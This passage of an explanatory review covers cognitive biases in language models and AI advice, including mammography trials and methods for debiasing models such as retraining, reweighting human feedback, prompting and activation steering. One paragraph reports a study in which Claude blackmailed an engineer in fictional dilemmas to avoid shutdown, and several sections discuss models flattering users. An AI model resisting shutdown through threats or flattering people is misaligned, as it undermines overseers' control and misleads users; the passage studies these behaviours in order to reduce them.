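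The experiment also suggests that people can be selective about when they stick to their first answer. Among participants whose confidence was a good guide to their accuracy, 48% of the less confident moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the more confident, which is roughly what we would expect if people took advice sensibly. Where confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, it made less difference to whether people moved towards the advice.

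None of these studies isolates choice-supportive bias. People may resist advice because they chose their answer, or because they still believe the reasons that led them to it. Separating the two would take a comparison like the one in the memory experiments, where some people choose an answer and others are given the same answer and reasons. Until someone makes that comparison with AI advice, the evidence supports the claim that people resist advice more when they already have an opinion, but not that having chosen the opinion adds to their resistance.

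### Breast screening with and without AI

Experiments with planted errors give people far more bad advice than a good system would, so they can't show whether AI does more good than harm in practice. Researchers have studied AI advice in mammography, the use of X-rays to screen for breast cancer, both in such experiments and in practice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

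| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the suggestions didn't come from a real AI, and the researchers chose how many would be wrong.

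Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) tested a real AI system in a randomised trial of 105,915 women in Sweden, published in *The Lancet*. For half of the women, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. For the other half, the AI system decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, versus 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload.

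The remaining cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds, at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial showed that this rate was no worse with AI, which was its main aim, but the reduction could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, some of which may have been slow-growing and never have caused harm.

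The trial tested a whole screening process, including the use of AI to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. It did not measure how well individual radiologists weighed the AI's advice. Some may have followed wrong suggestions, as the radiologists in the experiment did, but screening can still detect more cancers overall if the AI helps radiologists find more cancers than it causes them to miss.

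## Attempts to remove the bias from models

Biased AI advice can still help people on average, but it would help more if the model evaluated its own choices fairly. Researchers have tried to reduce models' biases by retraining them, changing how they learn from human feedback, letting them reason for longer and adding instructions to prompts. Most of this work targets biases such as anchoring. Zhuang and colleagues designed what they describe as the first method for reducing choice-supportive bias.

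### Training on balanced examples

The method, Reasoning Dependency Generation, follows from their explanation of the bias, in which models have learned to link being chosen with being good. It trains a model on examples in which an option's features have nothing to do with whether the option won:

1. Language models invent options with plain names, such as "Car A" and "Car B", so that opinions about real products can't influence the answers. They also write good, bad and neutral features for each option, and two models check the labels.
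2. A program declares one option the winner at random and asks for an assessment of some of its features. A matching question reverses the result and asks about the same features again.
3. Other examples test facts. The model picks an option, then says which option had each feature on a list that includes some features none of them had.

Suppose the Mill Street flat has a shared entrance, which could be good or bad. Anna has chosen Mill Street in one example and Park Road in the other, but the model should describe the entrance the same way in both. Before training, the model writes the answers itself, following an instruction not to let the decision influence its assessment.

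Zhuang and colleagues retrained GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 on 2,000 examples of assessments and then 500 examples about facts. They repeated the memory and evaluation tests before and after the retraining, using films and products instead of the invented options.

### What the 94.3% and 81.5% measure

In the evaluation test, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's scores for chosen and rejected options fell from 4.30 points to 0.23, a reduction of about 95%. The average reduction for the four models was 94.3%.

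In the memory test, bias is measured as the average size of two gaps in accuracy between chosen and rejected options, one for good features and one for bad features. For GPT-4o-mini, the gaps were 0.321 and 0.096, which average 0.21. After training, the average fell to 0.03, a reduction of about 84%. Across the four models, the reduction averaged 81.5%.

Neither percentage measures accuracy. A memory gap also closes if a model becomes equally bad at remembering both options, and a model that guessed at random would have no gap. The paper's accuracy figures suggest that something like this may have happened. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 each matched about 85% of the original features to the right option before training, and about 50% afterwards.

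A less alarming possibility is that the figures after training are shares rather than accuracies, as GPT-4o-mini's may have been even before training. Each model's figures for good features add up to 100% after training, whereas Qwen3-235B's added up to 166% before, so the paper may have mixed two measures in one table. Until someone resolves this, the 81.5% is weak evidence that the retrained models remember the options better.

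The evaluation result is more convincing, because a score near zero is correct for a neutral trait. But a model could also score near zero by describing everything blandly, and the test would not detect whether it had become equally noncommittal about a flaw such as a damp bathroom. The loss of general ability was small, with each model's score on a broad knowledge test falling by about one percentage point.

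### Does the training carry over to other situations?

The tests used films and products that were new to the retrained models, but the same two tasks as the training: assessing features after a decision and matching a list of features to options. The results therefore show that the training carries over to new subjects. An ordinary conversation, where nobody asks about neutral traits, would be a much harder test.

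Zhuang and colleagues also trained versions of the models on only one kind of example, and the results suggest that the training does not carry over easily from one kind of task to another. Training on examples of assessments reduced the evaluation gap by 88% but increased the memory gap by about 20%. Training on examples about facts reduced both gaps, the memory gap by 54% and the evaluation gap by 39%, perhaps because those examples also included choosing and comparing options.

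A similar problem appeared when Anthropic tried to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model had behaved well. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also explained the ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such replies reduced it to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

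Training worked better with quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These examples produced the same improvement on the test with 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did best in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues think the examples worked because they taught ethical reasoning as well as correct behaviour.

Blackmail is not a cognitive bias, so the comparison is limited. Kutasov and colleagues also think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one trick for getting round a model's safeguards. If choice-supportive bias is a narrow habit, Zhuang and colleagues' approach could be enough. The different results for memory and evaluation make this less likely, since training on one did not fix the other.

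A better test would give the retrained models tasks that are nothing like those they were trained on. Researchers could check whether the models still become overconfident when they can see their first answer, or still overrate their own code. They could also use the approach that worked for Claude, training a model to give people balanced advice about their past choices and then testing how it judges its own past choices.

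*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five techniques that reduce stereotyping in people into training examples and instructions for models. These reduced bias by up to 14.8% on kinds of social bias that the training had not covered. But unlike a stereotype, choice-supportive bias has no fixed target, so it may be harder to unlearn in general.

### Giving suspect feedback less weight

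Another approach changes how a model learns from people's ratings. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, by Tiffany Horter and colleagues, starts from the usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (reward of A − reward of B))

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The "rationality" parameter β describes how reliably people choose the answer with the higher reward. (This β is different from the one in the earlier formula for how training amplifies flattery.) If A's reward is higher by 2, people choose A 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 60% of the time when β is 0.2. A choice made at low β is therefore weak evidence of which answer is better.

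Developers usually give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that bias influenced a particular choice, and then set

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to a half, and k sets how sharply it drops. With θ at 0.5 and k at 5, a choice that is 80% likely to be biased gets a β of about 0.2, and one that is 20% likely to be biased gets about 0.8.

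Suppose four annotators compare two replies to Anna, who has asked whether signing for Mill Street was wise. Three prefer a flattering reply and one prefers a candid reply. During training, each choice pulls the reward model towards the preferred reply, with a strength of

β × (1 − the probability that the reward model gave to that choice)

If the two replies start with equal rewards, that probability is 0.5. The table adds up the pulls.

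| | Pull towards flattery | Pull towards candour | Reply with the higher reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| β is 1 for every choice | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | Flattering, by 1.1 |
| β is 0.2 for every choice | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.1 | Flattering, by 5.5 |
| β is 0.2 for the three suspect choices and 0.8 for the other | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.4 | Candid, by about 0.5 |

Lowering β for every choice doesn't help, because the three votes for the flattering reply still outweigh the one against it. The final gap in rewards even grows, since a lower β requires a larger gap to explain the same three-to-one vote. Lowering β only for suspect choices lets one good judgement outweigh three bad ones.

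Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases, each with a correct answer and an answer that a biased person would give. They simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer, trained Mistral 7B on the annotators' choices, and measured how often the model then answered correctly. Before this training, it gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

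| Biased choices for each correct one | Correct afterwards, same β for all | Correct afterwards, β adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased answers had a three-to-one majority, training with a fixed β made the model give them almost every time, much as the face classifier exaggerated the bias in its labels. Adjusting β prevented this and made the model more accurate than it was before training. It also raised the accuracy of a second model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

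The method depends on how well the judge detects bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected at least 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four biases that it detected little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge, using 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases for which it tended to pick the wrong answer as biased, and then reversing its verdicts for those biases.

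Real annotators would be a harder test than the simulated ones, which made textbook errors on questions with known answers. A judge model trained on text about those errors can recognise them. Flattery might be harder to catch, especially if the judge also favours agreeable replies. Reweighting could also come too late, since OLMo 2's tendency to stick to a planted answer rose most before its developers had used any human preferences.

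Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a model decide which human judgements count risks being paternalistic. The risk is greatest when annotators have the authority to decide how a model should behave, because discounting their choices then overrules them.

### More time to reason

If quick judgements cause bias, models that reason for longer should be less biased. Obada Kraishan tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* with 30 scenarios covering six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment, availability and confirmation bias. Seven models from four families answered each scenario with and without a biasing detail. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens for the reasoning models and recorded how many they used.

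Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model, and reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly. The biasing details shifted the reasoning models' answers slightly more, by 3% of the answer scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Raising the limit on reasoning tokens did not always make the models reason for longer. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every limit above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between about 1,100 and 1,600 tokens at every setting, often exceeding the lowest limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the clearest test because its reasoning ranged from nothing to an average of 620 tokens. Its bias stayed about the same across that range. The study can't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning.

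Only anchoring moved the models' answers in the same direction as people's, by an average of 16% of the scale. The framing effect was reliably reversed. Escalation of commitment also leaned the opposite way in all seven models, as it had in o4-mini's investments, but this could be chance because each bias had only five scenarios. Reversed effects are still biases, because an irrelevant detail changes the answer, and a method that simply pushes models away from human errors could make them worse.

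Kraishan also tried asking the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

### Instructions against bias

Zhuang and colleagues compared their retraining with four kinds of prompt developed to reduce social bias. The table shows the average change in bias across the same four models.

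| Method | Evaluation gap | Memory gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −94% | −82% |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | −88% | +105% |
| Counterfactual prompt | −74% | +441% |
| Explicit instruction | −65% | −30% |
| Self-debiasing prompt | −55% | +69% |

All four prompts substantially reduced the evaluation gap without retraining. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-R1's gap from 5.37 to 0.01, although the model already reasons at length. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's results, but he did not test choice-supportive bias. What the prompt tells the model to think about may also matter more than how long it thinks.

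Three of the prompts made the memory bias worse on average. The percentage changes exaggerate this, because Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 had small memory gaps to begin with, but some of the increase was real. Without the counterfactual prompt, DeepSeek-R1 correctly attributed 87% of the good features of the options it had chosen and 81% of those of the options it had rejected. With it, the figures fell to 78% and 29%.

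The explicit instruction has the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. It reduced both gaps on average, and Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 still placed nearly 80% of features correctly. But Qwen3-235B, which had almost no evaluation bias without the instruction, began to favour the rejected options about as much as it had favoured the chosen ones.

*CogBias* (April 2026) also found that the same instruction can reduce one bias and worsen another. The study tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias, with prompts that told the models, for example, to think carefully and use only objective facts.

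| Family | Example | Change with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking whichever option comes first | +40.5 points |
| Social | Filling gaps with stereotypes | +5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring an answer because of its position | About −1 point |
| Judgement | Anchoring, sunk costs | −4.4 points |

A positive figure means less bias. The large improvement on response biases may not come from the instruction, because the version with the instruction also shuffled the options. Suppose a model always answers that living standards will "get better", and the original question lists that option first. Shuffling the options makes the model look less biased toward the first position even if it never changes its answer.

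The average for judgement biases combines very different results. The instruction improved accuracy by 6.6 points on the framing effect but reduced it by 13.4 on the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person's other qualities seem better. A model does something similar when it interprets a chosen candidate's neutral traits favourably, so a general warning against bias might not help there.

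### Steering a model's activations

The same researchers tried to remove bias by changing the activations of Llama and Qwen as they answered. They gave each model two sets of prompts, one encouraging it to trust a mental shortcut and the other to question that shortcut. The average difference in activations between the two sets gave them a "bias direction". They then multiplied this direction by a number called the steering strength and subtracted the result from the model's activations as it answered new questions.

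*CogBias* reports that this reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. But at the strength used for comparison, random directions reduced bias about as much. In all eight combinations of model and bias family, the difference between the learned direction and random ones could easily have been due to chance. Disturbing the model seems to have mattered more than the direction, so the result is weak evidence that the researchers found where a bias is stored.

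Steering also reduces models' general ability more than the summary figures suggest. The paper reports that Llama lost less than one percentage point on average across 25 tests of general ability. Those tests used a steering strength of 0.1, but the main reductions in Llama's bias needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0. In an early trial, accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of only 0.5. The researchers steered Qwen more strongly in the ability tests, and it lost 19 points on average when they targeted judgement biases.

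### What a user can do

Anna can't retrain a chatbot or steer its activations, but she can control the text it receives. The measure with the most direct evidence is removing the chatbot's first answer from that text, which prevented an unwarranted rise in Gemma's confidence when Kumaran and colleagues tried it. Some chat apps let users do this by editing an earlier message, which discards the replies that followed.

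Models that can't see their earlier answers are also more easily swayed when someone contradicts them. If Anna removes the chatbot's recommendation but mentions that her brother prefers Park Road, she may replace one bias with another, so she should leave out both opinions.

A fresh conversation should work for the same reason, but this is an inference, since the experiments blanked out answers in artificial prompts. It also fails if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or if Anna describes the flats from memory and includes her own mistakes. Pasting in the original listings avoids the second problem. The new conversation may also give a different answer by chance. If a model recommends Mill Street 55% of the time, two independent conversations will give different answers about half the time. Anna can learn from this that the model has no strong reason to prefer either flat.

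Neutral wording means leaving out clues about which answer the user wants or who made the choice. *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts on Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) tests models with leading remarks such as "I think the answer is (B)". Anna would do better to ask how the two flats compare than whether she was right to sign for Mill Street. Removing only the words "by you" left most of the gap in the evaluation test, so it is probably safer not to mention the decision at all. But some questions depend on the decision. A chatbot can't advise Anna on whether to move out unless she mentions that she has signed a lease.

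*DeFrame* (2026) automates part of this. The model rewrites a question in the opposite framing (a positive question becomes a negative one, for instance), works out guidelines for a fair answer, and then revises its first reply. The method targets social bias. It could plausibly help with choice-supportive bias too, but that is untested. It also requires extra steps for every question.

Anna could also ask the chatbot for the best case for the flat it rejected. Psychologists use a similar technique with people, called "consider the opposite", and *Could you be wrong* (2025) suggests asking models the question in its title. Debating models became less overconfident when they had to consider why their opponent might win. But of Zhuang and colleagues' four prompts, the counterfactual one is probably the closest to Anna's request, and it greatly worsened some models' memory of the options. Models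 can also argue fluently for almost anything, so a persuasive case for Park Road does not mean that it is the better flat. Anna would still need to check each claim against the listings.

Comparing the options side by side may be safer than asking for a speech in favour of one. Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that giving ChatGPT descriptions of people's choices between gambles could make its own choices more biased. When they asked it to judge all the gambles together instead of one at a time, this happened only for gambles with equal gains and losses, where avoiding losses did not conflict with the expected payoff. Anna could ask for a table that rates both flats on rent, light, noise and damp before the chatbot recommends either. If she fills in her own ratings first, she gets some of the protection that the trainee teachers got from judging first, and she can see exactly where her ratings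 differ from the chatbot's.
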